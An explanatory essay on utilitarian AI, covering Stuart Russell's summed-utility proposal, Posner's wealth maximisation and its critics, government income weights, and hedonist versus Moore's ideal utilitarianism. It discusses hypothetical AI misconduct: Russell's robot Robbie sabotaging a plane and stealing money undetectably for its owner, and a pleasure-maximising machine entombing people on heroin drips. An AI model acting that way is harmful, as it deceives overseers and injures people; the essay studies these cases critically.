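# Utilitarian AI: adding up everyone's utility, and whether mental states of intrinsic worth should count

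## What it means for a machine to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities

A utilitarian AI chooses the available action that makes the sum of everyone's utilities largest. A person's utility is a number representing how good an outcome is for that person. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the ethical tradition of the British philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied it to machines in chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI systems under human control.

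Whether adding is the right way to combine people's interests is open to dispute, and so is what the numbers measure. They could measure money, pleasure, the worth of a state of mind or the satisfaction of a preference. A machine that added up one of these would often act differently from one that added up another.

### Utility, expected utility and the sum

AI researchers took the concept of utility from a much older theory of rational choice, whose history Russell (2022) sketches in *If We Succeed*. In the seventeenth century the French theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should maximise expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli later replaced external value, typically money, with an internal quantity that he called utility. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar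 Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she acts as though she had a utility function and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. One of these axioms is that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach also gives a way to assign the numbers. A person's best outcome gets a utility of 1 and her worst gets 0. If she is indifferent between having some outcome in between for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.7 for her. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, much as they are for a temperature scale, but everything else about it is fixed. This does no harm when a machine serves one person, but when it adds up the utilities of several people, stretching one person's scale makes that person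 count for more.

To apply the utilitarian rule, the machine works out each person's expected utility under each action and adds the results. It then takes the action *a* for which this total is largest:

Σᵢ Σₛ P(s | a) × Uᵢ(s)

Here *i* runs over all persons and *s* over all possible outcomes. P(s | a) is the probability of outcome *s* if the machine takes action *a*, and Uᵢ(s) is the utility of that outcome for person *i*. The machine's owner is one person among the rest, and the machine does not appear in the formula.

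Maximising the sum of everyone's utilities differs from taking a vote. For example, a machine might have to choose between two plans that affect three people, where the outcome of each plan is known for certain.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Plan B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Plan B would win a majority vote by two to one, but the utilitarian machine chooses plan A because its total utility is 18, compared with 12 for plan B. A vote counts only which plan each person prefers, while the sum also includes by how much. The first person is 8 better off under plan A than under plan B, and the other two are each 1 worse off.

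Uncertainty can reverse the choice. If plan A might fail and leave all three people at zero, its expected sum is 18 times the probability that it works, so the machine chooses it over a certain 12 only when that probability is above two thirds. Rescaling one person's utilities can also affect the choice. Dividing the first person's utilities by four, to 2.5 and 0.5, makes the two plans tie at 10.5. Adding utilities therefore requires some reason to think that one unit is the same amount of good for each person.

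### From one owner to everyone

Russell begins by criticising what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine may pursue the wrong thing very effectively. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later summary by Russell, lists three principles he would use to replace the standard model: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

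These principles are easiest to apply with one human, whom Russell calls Harriet, and one robot, Robbie. When there are many people, the simplest proposal is for Robbie to ignore everyone except Harriet, his owner. *Human Compatible* gives an example in which Harriet has forgotten her twentieth-anniversary dinner and agreed to meet the secretary-general that same evening. Robbie arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Robbie served Harriet's preferences, he would never do this for a scrupulous Harriet, because she would not want such help, but for an indifferent Harriet he might also steal money from online bank accounts.

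Russell doubts that rules could contain a machine like this. Strict liability would make the owner or manufacturer responsible for whatever the robot does, as a dog's owner is for a bite, but he thinks this would only lead Robbie to delay planes and steal money undetectably. Robbie could also behave intolerably within the law. He would jump the queue at the supermarket whenever he could, and he would walk past a stranger having a heart attack to stop Harriet's ice cream from melting. Legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes that machines found. A Harriet who wanted others to suffer would be worse than an indifferent one.

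This is a good argument for giving other people some weight, but it doesn't settle how much. Russell moves from this argument to maximising the sum of utilities through consequentialism, the view that people should judge choices by their expected consequences. He thinks it suits machines because people build machines to bring about consequences. A consequentialist machine may still follow moral rules most of the time, just as a chess program wins more often by using a catalogue of standard openings than by working out every move. It must also take a broad view of consequences. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, a robot that carried her to the summit would deprive her of the challenge.

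Russell calls it incoherent to object to consequentialism on the grounds that it would have undesirable consequences. This argument does not apply to critics who think certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Russell's answer to them is that the unhappiness people feel when someone breaks a moral rule is itself a consequence, though not one of infinite weight.

A machine whose actions affect several people needs a way to weigh the consequences for all of them. Russell calls giving equal weight to everyone's preferences "one plausible answer" and equates it with maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. He credits the idea to Bentham and Mill and finds forerunners in Epicurus and in the Chinese book *Mozi*, which promotes "inclusive care". He also cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that derives a weighted sum of utilities from a few assumptions about rational choice.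 Such impartiality is easier to ask of a machine than of a person. Russell points out that humans have rights that may conflict with a duty to act for others, whereas people will certainly require robots to sacrifice themselves to save human lives.

However, no one would buy a robot that gave everyone's utility strictly equal weight. When Harriet came home starving after a long day, Robbie might tell her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia needed his help more urgently. Without buyers, no one would build such a robot, and humanity would get no benefit from it. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him, and suggests that society could compensate her for its claim on Robbie's services. If loyalty means giving the owner's utility more weight, the robots people bought would maximise a weighted sum, and richer owners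 might buy more weight.

Russell has never presented adding up utilities as a finished design. *If We Succeed* lists as an open research problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he has also raised the concern that many AI researchers implicitly make utilitarian assumptions when they program algorithms.

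His recent interviews restate the principles that accompany the sum more than the sum itself. According to the introductory summary of *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he recommends AI that is never completely certain of its objective and that, when it lacks knowledge, acts in the interests of all humanity and not of a single user. In *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, Sinha quotes his objection that today's systems are acquiring objectives of their own, which conflicts directly with the first of his three principles.

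In October 2026 Russell went further in a conversation with the technology publication The Information. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that he called perfect alignment between machines and people unattainable and said he regretted introducing the term in 2014. This is consistent with his second principle, which already assumed that a machine would start out not knowing what people want. His remarks concern how well a machine can know people's preferences, not how it should combine them.

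### Whether one sum can respect many values

Russell says the most common misunderstanding of his proposal is that he wants to install a single value system in machines. Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, had raised a similar worry about AI alignment in general in April 2024. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, he argued that no one conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples, and asked which values AI systems were supposed to follow.

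In a reply that Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell distinguishes two meanings of "value". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, while in economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, the degree of desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". A machine that adds up utilities needs to predict which life each person would prefer, but it does not need moral values of its own. In principle, it could hold a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. *Human Compatible* compares such a machine to a chef who learns to cook different dishes for different customers without coming to share their tastes.

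On this basis Russell claims that even a simple utilitarian AI would implement the plurality that Gardels wanted. If an action affects only Chinese people, the machine's choice will reflect their supposed communitarianism, and if it affects only Americans, their supposed individualism. If it affects both and their preferences conflict, whoever decides has to make a trade-off, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God.

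The reply is convincing for actions that affect only one group. It is less complete for conflicts between groups, because knowing that someone must make a trade-off does not settle which trade-off is right. Russell says, for example, that a person's right to life defeats, "every time", another person's religious belief that requires killing them, and that this sets an upper limit on the weight of such beliefs. A plain sum does not guarantee that result. If each of a million believers gained only 0.001 from a killing, their gains would add up to 1,000, which could be more than the victim lost. For the right to life to win every time, the designers would have to add a constraint to the sum or leave some preferences out of it.

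*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to challenge a more basic assumption in the reply, that there is a "true utility function" for Russell's machine to estimate. If some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, then no such function exists, even for one person. The paper grants that Russell's approach handles uncertainty better than its rivals do, but uncertainty about a number presupposes that the number exists. If it doesn't, more observation won't help the machine find it. Russell could fairly answer that people with incommensurable values still have to choose, and that each choice implies some rate of exchange between them. But that rate might result from the choice itself and from how the machine presented it, in which case the machine would partly be creating the preferences it was supposed to discover.

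### The sum of what?

Utilitarianism has "something of a bad name", Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, and he puts this down partly to simple misunderstandings of what it advocates. He names three:

- that it is incompatible with individual rights, since a utilitarian would supposedly remove one living person's organs to save five others;
- that it amounts to maximising total wealth;
- that it gives little weight to poetry or suffering.

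Russell answers that a policy of taking people's organs would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian would not even consider it. This answer works when people know about the policy, but less well when a machine could take the organs undetectably, and Russell's own case against loyal machines relies on how well a capable machine could hide its actions.

Russell uses the history of utilitarianism to show that utilitarians have cared about more than money. Bentham's version was about human happiness, so suffering counted from the start. Mill held that intellectual pleasures are worth far more than mere sensations. G. E. Moore went further and wanted to maximise mental states of intrinsic worth, with the contemplation of beauty as the chief example. Russell reports these views without adopting any of them. He says that utilitarian philosophers have no need to stipulate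 what human utility should contain, and that AI researchers have even less reason to do so. People can decide that for themselves, a principle that Harsanyi called preference autonomy.

Moore's theory counts beauty in the sum whether or not anyone cares for it. A machine of Russell's design would count poetry only to the extent that people preferred lives with poetry in them, so poetry would drop out of the total if they stopped wanting it.

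The first person's 10 under plan A could therefore stand for any of four things. Under wealth maximisation, it is the plan's monetary value to that person, measured by what they are willing and able to pay. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, it is the pleasure the plan brings them, minus the pain. Under Moore's ideal utilitarianism, it is the worth of the states of mind the plan produces in them, chiefly affection and the enjoyment of beauty, whether or not anyone wants those states. Under preference utilitarianism, which Harsanyi defended and which is closest to Russell's own position, it is how far the plan satisfies their own preferences.

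## Counting wealth

Russell regards it as a misunderstanding to think that utilitarianism means maximising total wealth. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar and judge who is the best-known advocate of wealth maximisation, also thought the two were different. In the 1970s he proposed wealth maximisation as a replacement for utilitarianism, mainly for courts, which constantly have to decide who should hold a right or bear a loss.

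Wealth in Posner's sense is the value of everything people have, not just their money. The value of a thing to a person is the most she is willing and able to pay for it or, if she already owns it, the least she would sell it for. A reader who pays $10 for a novel when she would have paid $25 has gained $15 of wealth.

### Posner's case

In *The Value of Wealth* (1980), Posner gave three reasons for rejecting utilitarianism: utility is hard to measure, it is unclear whose utility should count, and maximizing the sum can require monstrous acts. He thought wealth did better on all three points.

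Willingness to pay is easier to observe than happiness, because people reveal it whenever they buy, sell or turn down an offer. A judge can decide which of two neighbours values a strip of land more by comparing what each would pay for it, without comparing their feelings. Where there is no market, the court has to guess what people would pay. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng notes in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* (2016) that Posner admitted this but thought courts could guess reasonably accurately.

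Posner also thought utilitarians cared too much about consumption. People usually have to earn the money they bid with by producing what others want, so wealth maximisation rewards production. He wrote in 1985 that utilitarianism had no direct concern with production and would "sacrifice the frugal for the pleasure-loving". Ng replies that this ignores indirect effects, and that a utilitarian who looks beyond immediate pleasure has good reason to encourage saving and work.

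Adding up pleasures could favour letting a sadist hurt people if he enjoys it enough. In *The Economics of Justice* (1981), Posner argued that a system of wealth maximisation restrains the sadist, because he can spend only what he has and must pay his victims whatever they demand. The economist Peter Hammond, who reviewed the book in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization* (1982), accepted that this works fairly well for victims who can exercise their rights, but doubted that it would protect young children with callous parents or animals with cruel owners.

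Posner counted animals only as far as they add to wealth, so the right number of sheep depends on what they produce and what they cost to keep. He held that people who cannot earn enough to support themselves are "entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with money cares about them. He conceded that this "grates on modern sensibilities" but thought no major ethical system offered a way to avoid it. Hammond pointed out that most versions of utilitarianism do, because they count a person's utility whether or not she can earn.

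### The compensation test

Almost every change makes somebody worse off, so a court or government that waited for unanimous agreement would do very little. Posner therefore relied on the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay anything.

Suppose there is one dose of a treatment and two people want it.

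| | Higher earner | Lower earner |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Most they would pay | $300 | $100 |
| Payment as a share of income | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Utility of that payment | 0.0015 | 0.0050 |

Wealth maximisation gives the dose to the higher earner, who would pay at most $300 for it, while the lower earner would pay at most $100. The last row of the table instead measures utility by the natural logarithm of income. This assumes diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more she already has. On this measure, the treatment is worth ln(200,000) − ln(199,700), or about 0.0015, to the higher earner and ln(20,000) − ln(19,900), or about 0.0050, to the lower earner, so a machine that added up utilities would give the dose to the lower earner.

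Suppose the lower earner already has the dose and someone proposes moving it to the higher earner. The dose is worth $300 to the higher earner and about $100 to the lower earner, so the move passes the compensation test by about $200, whether or not the higher earner pays for it. If the higher earner pays $200, the higher earner's utility rises by about 0.0005 and the lower earner's by about 0.0049. If the higher earner pays nothing, total utility falls by about 0.0035.

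These figures require comparing two people's utilities, which Posner wanted to avoid. But anyone who uses total wealth to measure how well a society is doing also makes such a comparison. If utility is the logarithm of income, counting every dollar equally weights each person's utility in proportion to her income, so the higher earner's utility in this example counts ten times as much as the lower earner's.

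The total can also depend on who owns what. Ng shows this with two people and two goods, say, food and cloth. There are 100 units of each good. Jane thinks a unit of food is worth two units of cloth, and Karl thinks a unit of cloth is worth two units of food. If Jane owns everything, the society's wealth is 150 units of food. If Karl owns everything, it is 300. Transferring everything from Jane to Karl would therefore appear to double the society's wealth, although nobody has produced anything. Measured in cloth, the same transfer would appear to halve it.

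The compensation test can contradict itself for the same reason. Hammond notes that economists have known since 1941 that it can rank A above B and also B above A if the change is large enough to alter relative prices. Posner called the problem exaggerated, arguing that making drivers strictly liable for accidents, for instance, would not move prices so much that nobody could compare the society's wealth before and after. Hammond replied that this was an empirical question and that Posner had offered no figures. Ng sides with Posner on most decisions, since most are small. Posner's defence is weaker for a machine whose choices affect whole economies, because such choices move prices.

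### Dworkin's forced transfer

In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whether a society has any reason to want more wealth for its own sake. In his example, Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensating him and gives it to Amartya. This takes less time and trouble than letting them haggle, and it makes society $1 wealthier.

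Dworkin thought the transfer made society no better in any respect, which is a stronger claim than that it wronged Derek. If wealth were valuable in itself, even as one good among many, the extra dollar would be some reason for the transfer, and the wrong to Derek would have to outweigh it.

He then added that Derek is poor and sick, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would spend $3 on the chance that he might read it one day. The forced transfer still adds a dollar of wealth, but it plainly makes the two of them less happy in total. A defender of wealth maximisation could answer that societies that follow the rule generally become happier or freer. That may be true, but wealth is then only a means to happiness or freedom, and the defender has to show that it is a good means.

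Posner's reply defended wealth maximisation as "an ethically attractive guide to social policy", especially in the common law, which judges develop case by case. He also claimed that it explained many of the rules judges had already adopted. Neither point shows why the extra dollar is good. The rights he relied on against the sadist would also protect Derek, because the tyrant would have to pay Derek's price. But then Derek's consent, not the gain in wealth, would justify the transfer, and a court could no longer approve a change merely because the winners could have paid.

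In another 1980 article, Posner argued that even people whose losses are forced on them have consented. He compared them to people who buy lottery tickets, who accept the risk of losing when they buy and so are compensated in advance. Ng objects that many people who lose under the compensation test never agreed to such a risk, which is true of Derek.

By 1985 Posner had softened his position, calling wealth maximisation "an incomplete guide". He came to favour having judges attend to wealth and legislatures to its distribution, since courts have few tools for redistribution. In 2015 he described his position as a hybrid ethical system. Ng finds this pragmatism unsatisfactory because it contains no rule for trading one consideration off against another. A judge can settle such trade-offs case by case, but a machine that maximises something needs a set weight for each consideration.

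### Wealth as a means to welfare

Ng agrees with Dworkin that wealth has no value in itself. He writes that only extreme misers think otherwise, and that a society that maximised wealth alone might make 0.0001% of its people very rich while the rest starved. But he thinks courts and officials should usually count a dollar as a dollar, whoever receives it, and that governments should use taxes and benefits to reduce inequality. On this view, the higher earner gets the treatment and the government helps lower earners in some other way.

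He argues that promoting equality through means other than tax, such as a court ruling in favour of the poorer party, reduces the incentive to earn as much as achieving the same equality by taxing high earners more heavily. People earn money for what it will get them. If courts, car parks and hospitals all favour people with low incomes, a high income is worth less, so people have less incentive to earn one.

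The indirect route also wastes resources. Ng's example is cheap parking in a city centre, where spaces go to whoever arrives first. This lets people on low incomes park there, but drivers waste time and petrol looking for a space and add to congestion and pollution. If the city charged a price that matched supply to demand, and the government taxed the rich more and gave more to the poor, every income group could be as well off as before. The government would also have money left over, which could make every group better off. Ng published a proof of this in the *American Economic Review* in 1984.

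The result has limits, most of which Ng states. It applies to income groups, so a poor person who needs to park far more often than other poor people might still lose. It also does not cover decisions that create great inequality on their own. Giving $10,000 each to 100 million people produces the same total as giving $1 trillion to one person, but Ng would choose the first.

The biggest difficulty is that somebody has to carry out the redistribution. A judge might reasonably think that taxes are out of her hands and that she should help the poorer party when she can do so at little cost. Ng answers that decades of such decisions probably made the system look inefficient and so contributed to many countries' cuts in progressive taxation since the 1970s. He gives no data for this. He also confines his model to people of one nationality, who share a government that can tax and spend. A machine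 that adds everyone's utilities would have to choose between people in different countries, and no government taxes the citizens of rich countries to compensate those of poor ones on anything like the scale his argument requires.

### Correcting money for diminishing utility

The alternative is to adjust each person's dollars before adding them up. Economists who do this multiply a gain or loss to person *i* by an income weight:

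wᵢ = (y* / yᵢ)^η

Here yᵢ is the person's income and y* is a reference income, usually the median. The exponent η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. When η is 0, every dollar counts equally and the weighted total equals Posner's. When η is 1, utility is the logarithm of income and a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income.

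The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of η of 1.3, by Layard and colleagues in 2008, and 1.5, by Groom and Maddison in 2018, but adopts 1.0. The table applies these values, and the 1.4 that the US government chose in 2023, to the two patients. The higher earner's weight is fixed at 1, so the lower earner gets the treatment only if their $100 is worth more than $300 after weighting.

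| η | Weight on the lower earner's dollar | Weighted value of the lower earner's $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 |
| 1.0 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 1.3 | 20 | $2,000 |
| 1.4 | 25 | $2,500 |
| 1.5 | 32 | $3,200 |

The lower earner gets the treatment at any elasticity η above about 0.48, so economists' disagreement over its value does not affect this choice. It would if the higher earner were willing to pay $1,500, because the treatment would then go to her at an elasticity of 1.0 and to the lower earner at 1.3.

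The US value comes from Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. A November 2023 revision allowed agencies to use income weights. With the median as the reference income, a group on half the median had a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6. In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. That version calls for a description of who gains and who loses but has no income weights. The 2023 weights are therefore not in force in 2026.

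British officials who propose significant public spending must follow the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*. The 2022 edition set η at 1.3 for income weights, which gave a household on half the median income a weight of about 2.5. The government's web page for *The Green Book* lists that edition as withdrawn. The current edition, updated on 5 February 2026, tells officials to assess how a proposal affects different groups and places. The London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds that it restates the importance of distributional and spatial analysis but adds no major new guidance. In *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, Dan Corry (2026) called the new edition an encouraging update but argued that political will is the key to getting more productive investment into all parts of the country.

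The British government corrects for diminishing utility more consistently between generations than between people alive today. Its standard discount rate, which makes future benefits count for less than present ones, is 3.5% a year. Of this, 2.0 percentage points are an elasticity of 1.0 multiplied by expected income growth of 2% a year, because people in the future will probably be richer and an extra pound will do them less good. On these assumptions, incomes in thirty years will be about 80% higher, so £100 paid to people then counts for about £55 for this reason alone. Officials apply this correction routinely, but a pound to a poor person today counts for more than a pound to a rich one only if someone chooses to use weights.

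### What nobody pays for

Weights correct for how much money people have, but they can't account for something nobody would pay for, because zero times any weight is still zero. The weighted and unweighted totals both omit the suffering of an animal that no one cares about, and of a person who has no money and no one to pay on her behalf.

Poetry and friendship are harder to value. In Posner's sense, a poem that costs nothing to read has value if its readers would have paid for it, and otherwise has none, however good it is. Economists have ways of estimating such values, including asking people what they would pay, and the *Green Book* has a chapter on them. But the answers are hypothetical, so they lack some of the advantage that Posner claimed for money over happiness. Someone asked what she would pay to keep a friend may refuse to name a figure, and an analyst could record her refusal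 as zero, an enormous sum or no answer.

The UK government defines social value as whatever affects the wellbeing of people in the United Kingdom, including justice, security and the environment, and it accepts that some costs and benefits cannot be expressed in money. Officials describe these in words or in other units and set them beside the monetary total. The choice between options is a "balanced judgement", so having the highest ratio of benefits to costs is not enough for an option to be chosen. A machine that maximised only the monetary total would leave out the costs and benefits that have no monetary value assigned.

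## Counting states of mind, from pleasure to intrinsic worth

Hedonistic utilitarianism counts only how creatures feel, so it includes an animal's pain even if nobody would pay to relieve it.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore agreed that states of mind matter most but denied that pleasure measures their worth. If two people enjoyed themselves equally, Moore could still judge one to be in a far better state because of what she was enjoying and how well she understood it. A machine that added up mental states of intrinsic worth would have to detect and quantify this difference, which a machine that added up only pleasure would ignore.

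### Bentham's measurements and Mill's judges

Bentham explained how to measure a pleasure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For the person who feels it, a pleasure counts for more if it is more intense, lasts longer, is more certain or comes sooner. Bentham also considered whether the act that produces it is likely to lead to further pleasure, which he called fecundity, and unlikely to lead to pain, which he called purity. If the act affects several people, he also considered their number, which he called extent.

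Most of these factors fit the formula for an expected sum. Certainty is the probability of an outcome, extent is the number of people included in the sum, and fecundity and purity cover later gains and losses, which are added to the same sum. Nearness fits badly, because a pleasure next year is no smaller than the same pleasure today. The later utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought nearness mattered only because distant pleasures are less certain.

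Suppose a machine is planning someone's evening. A night of drinking would give her pleasure of intensity 6 for two hours, or 12 units. It would also carry an 80% chance of a five-hour hangover of intensity 3, which is 12 units of expected pain, so the net value is zero. A concert would give her pleasure of intensity 4 for two hours and an hour of happy recollection at intensity 2, for a total of 10 units, so the machine books the concert.

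Bentham valued pleasures by their quantity, whatever their source. He wrote that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry, and more valuable if it gives more pleasure. Critics called this a philosophy fit for pigs. Mill answered them in *Utilitarianism* (1861) by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. His test was to ask people who know two pleasures which one they prefer. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is higher in quality. Mill expected such judges to choose the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination.

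A machine could carry out this test by asking people. But most people who know both poetry and push-pin well chose to study poetry, so their answers may reflect only what kind of person takes up poetry. The phrase "any quantity" also makes it hard to add pleasures up. If no amount of a lower pleasure can equal a higher one, a minute of one reader's enjoyment outweighs a hot bath for everyone on Earth, and the machine would consider lower pleasures only when the higher ones were tied. To avoid this, the machine would have to count a higher pleasure as some finite multiple of a lower one, but Mill did not say what that multiple should be.

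In chapter 3 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that Mill had contradicted himself. If pleasure is the only good, one pleasure can be better than another only by containing more pleasure. Similarly, Moore argued, someone who believed that colour is the only good would have no reason to prefer red to blue, since both are equally colours. Either Mill's judges are detecting a larger amount of pleasure, so quality is just quantity, or they are responding to something besides pleasure, so pleasure is not the only good.

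Moore also attacked Mill's proof that happiness is desirable. Mill had argued that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore replied that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, and people desire many things that are not worth desiring.

### Felt goodness

A hedonist can escape the contradiction by giving up Mill's ranking, on which it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette gives it up in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023). She thinks a very happy pig may well have a more intrinsically valuable life than a barely happy human. People can solve problems that pigs can't, which makes them useful to others but doesn't make their pleasure count for more.

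Rawlette's main argument is that only in pleasure and pain do people observe value rather than merely judge it to be there. She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in conscious experience. After colours, sounds and smells are listed, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". An accurate description of these feelings therefore includes an evaluation. In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, written under her earlier surname (Hewitt, 2008), Rawlette argued that people get their concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness from such feelings. A creature that had never felt pleasure or pain might still pursue some things and avoid others, but it would have no idea what could justify this.

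The best argument for hedonism is that it explains how we know what is good or bad, which other theories of value have difficulty explaining. A person who burns her hand knows from the experience itself, without needing a theory, that the pain is bad.

Other philosophers think pain is bad only because people mind it. Rawlette cites Christine Korsgaard's remark that pain would not hurt if you could relax and enjoy it. In reply, Rawlette points to patients who, after morphine or a lobotomy, still feel the sensation of an injury but no longer find it bad. She argues that these patients have lost a feeling and not just a tendency to avoid harm, since reflexes can pull a limb away without conscious pain, and newborn babies feel pain without being able to plan an escape.

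She also describes the work of Paul Brand, a doctor who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The sensors warned the patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients did not stop. When Brand's team tried a system that caused pain where the patients still had feeling, they switched it off. This is good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that information doesn't. It doesn't show whether pain is bad apart from the sufferer's wish for it to end, because the patients clearly had that wish.

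Pleasures must also have something in common for a machine to add them together. Rawlette reports that opiates relieve both physical pain and, in many animals, distress at separation. She also cites experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac and others, in which people rated very different pleasures and discomforts on one scale and then tended to make the choices with the highest total rating. The experiments are stronger evidence than the opiate findings, since two experiences could share some brain chemistry and still feel different. They suggest that one person can weigh physical and mental pleasures against each other, but not that two people's ratings mean the same thing.

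Rawlette gives three reasons for counting everyone's feelings. When she is in pain, she feels that anyone who can help ought to, not just that she has a reason to help herself. Nothing about the badness of a pain specifies who should relieve it. She also doubts that people are connected to their future selves deeply enough to have a special reason to prevent their own future pain. She claims in the dissertation that the value of feelings is strictly additive, so the best world is the one with the greatest balance of good feeling over bad.

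A machine built on this view would respect differences in taste, since different things please different people. But it would base its choices on what will actually please them, not on what they expect will.

### Concrete coffins and heroin drips

HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* reports a warning that Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave to The Telegraph. He said a network of powerful machines told to "keep humans safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", and one told to prevent human suffering might kill everyone. His point was that people may not give an AI the controls they meant to.

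A hedonist can reply that neither command expresses hedonistic utilitarianism. The concrete results from the word "safe", which a hedonist would not have included. Killing everyone would end all suffering, but it would also prevent all future pleasure, so a machine that maximised pleasure minus pain would do it only if it expected present and future people to experience more pain than pleasure.

Heroin is also a poor way to produce pleasure, because the same dose has less effect over time and withdrawal is painful. Rawlette adds that any machine that keeps people in permanent bliss but cuts them off from the outside world, like the experience machine in Robert Nozick's thought experiment, leaves them unable to act to protect their future happiness. If a drip failed, the person in the coffin could not repair it or warn anyone.

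These replies depend on the limits of real drugs and machines. If a drug never lost its effect, the supply never failed, and it gave pleasure of intensity 10 for 24 hours a day, the daily total would be 240 units. A good ordinary life, with an average intensity of 3 over 16 waking hours, would total 48. A machine that added up pleasure would therefore choose the coffins, which produce five times as much. It would not have to keep the people if it could build minds that felt more pleasure for the same electricity.

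Rawlette accepts much of this. She writes that plugging in "starts to look a lot less crazy" if a machine were so intelligent and reliable that human abilities had become unnecessary. Her position is consistent, but it makes her objection to the coffins a practical one that would lapse as the technology improved. Designers could forbid the drips outright, though they would then be protecting something other than pleasure and would have to say what it was.

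### Moore's method of isolation

Moore thought that pleasure alone is worth very little, and he had a method for showing it. In "The Ideal", chapter 6 of *Principia Ethica*, he asks readers to imagine a thing existing entirely by itself, without causes or effects, and to judge whether its existence would be good. To compare two things, they imagine two worlds, each containing only one of them, and ask which world is better.

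The method is meant to keep people from mistaking a necessary means for something good in itself. Moore's example is freedom. Perhaps nothing very good can exist without it, but he thought a world containing only freedom would be worthless. A machine built on his theory would protect freedom only for what it led to.

Chapter 3 applies the method to pleasure, using Plato's dialogue *Philebus*. In it, Socrates describes a life full of the most intense pleasure but without memory, knowledge or even the awareness of being pleased. He calls this the life of a shellfish, and his opponent cannot bring himself to choose it. Moore concluded that pleasure nobody is aware of is worth nothing. He also thought that awareness of pleasure, with nothing else in the mind, was plainly not all that anyone could want.

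In the same chapter, Moore responds to Sidgwick, who had said that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. Moore thought it was rational. He described two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever can. One has everything people most admire, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is one heap of filth. Moore held that it is still better for the beautiful world to exist.

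This example is hard to judge because a reader who pictures the beautiful world is in effect looking at it. Moore himself soon made little use of it. *The Ideal* describes the value of unseen beauty as "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty.

He thought the most valuable things by far are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He considered this so obvious, once people understood the question, that it might seem a platitude. But he also claimed that only these things could justify performing any public or private duty. A machine that applied this view literally would treat hospitals, courts and economic growth as ways to produce more affection and enjoyment of beauty.

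The method of isolation does not help when two people imagine the same world and judge it differently. Moore admitted that many of his judgements would seem arbitrary, and he was content for readers to take his results as an illustration of the method. *Principia Ethica* became a kind of bible for the Bloomsbury Group, a circle of English writers and artists who already put friendship and art first. One can reasonably wonder whether Moore discovered what is valuable or described what people like him enjoyed.

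### The parts of aesthetic enjoyment

Moore's *The Ideal* divides a valuable appreciation of beauty into an awareness of the qualities that make a thing beautiful, an emotion that suits them and, in the best cases, a true belief that the thing exists. Moore did not think that standing in front of a masterpiece was good in itself, since a person can look at a beautiful picture without noticing those qualities and so see nothing beautiful in it.

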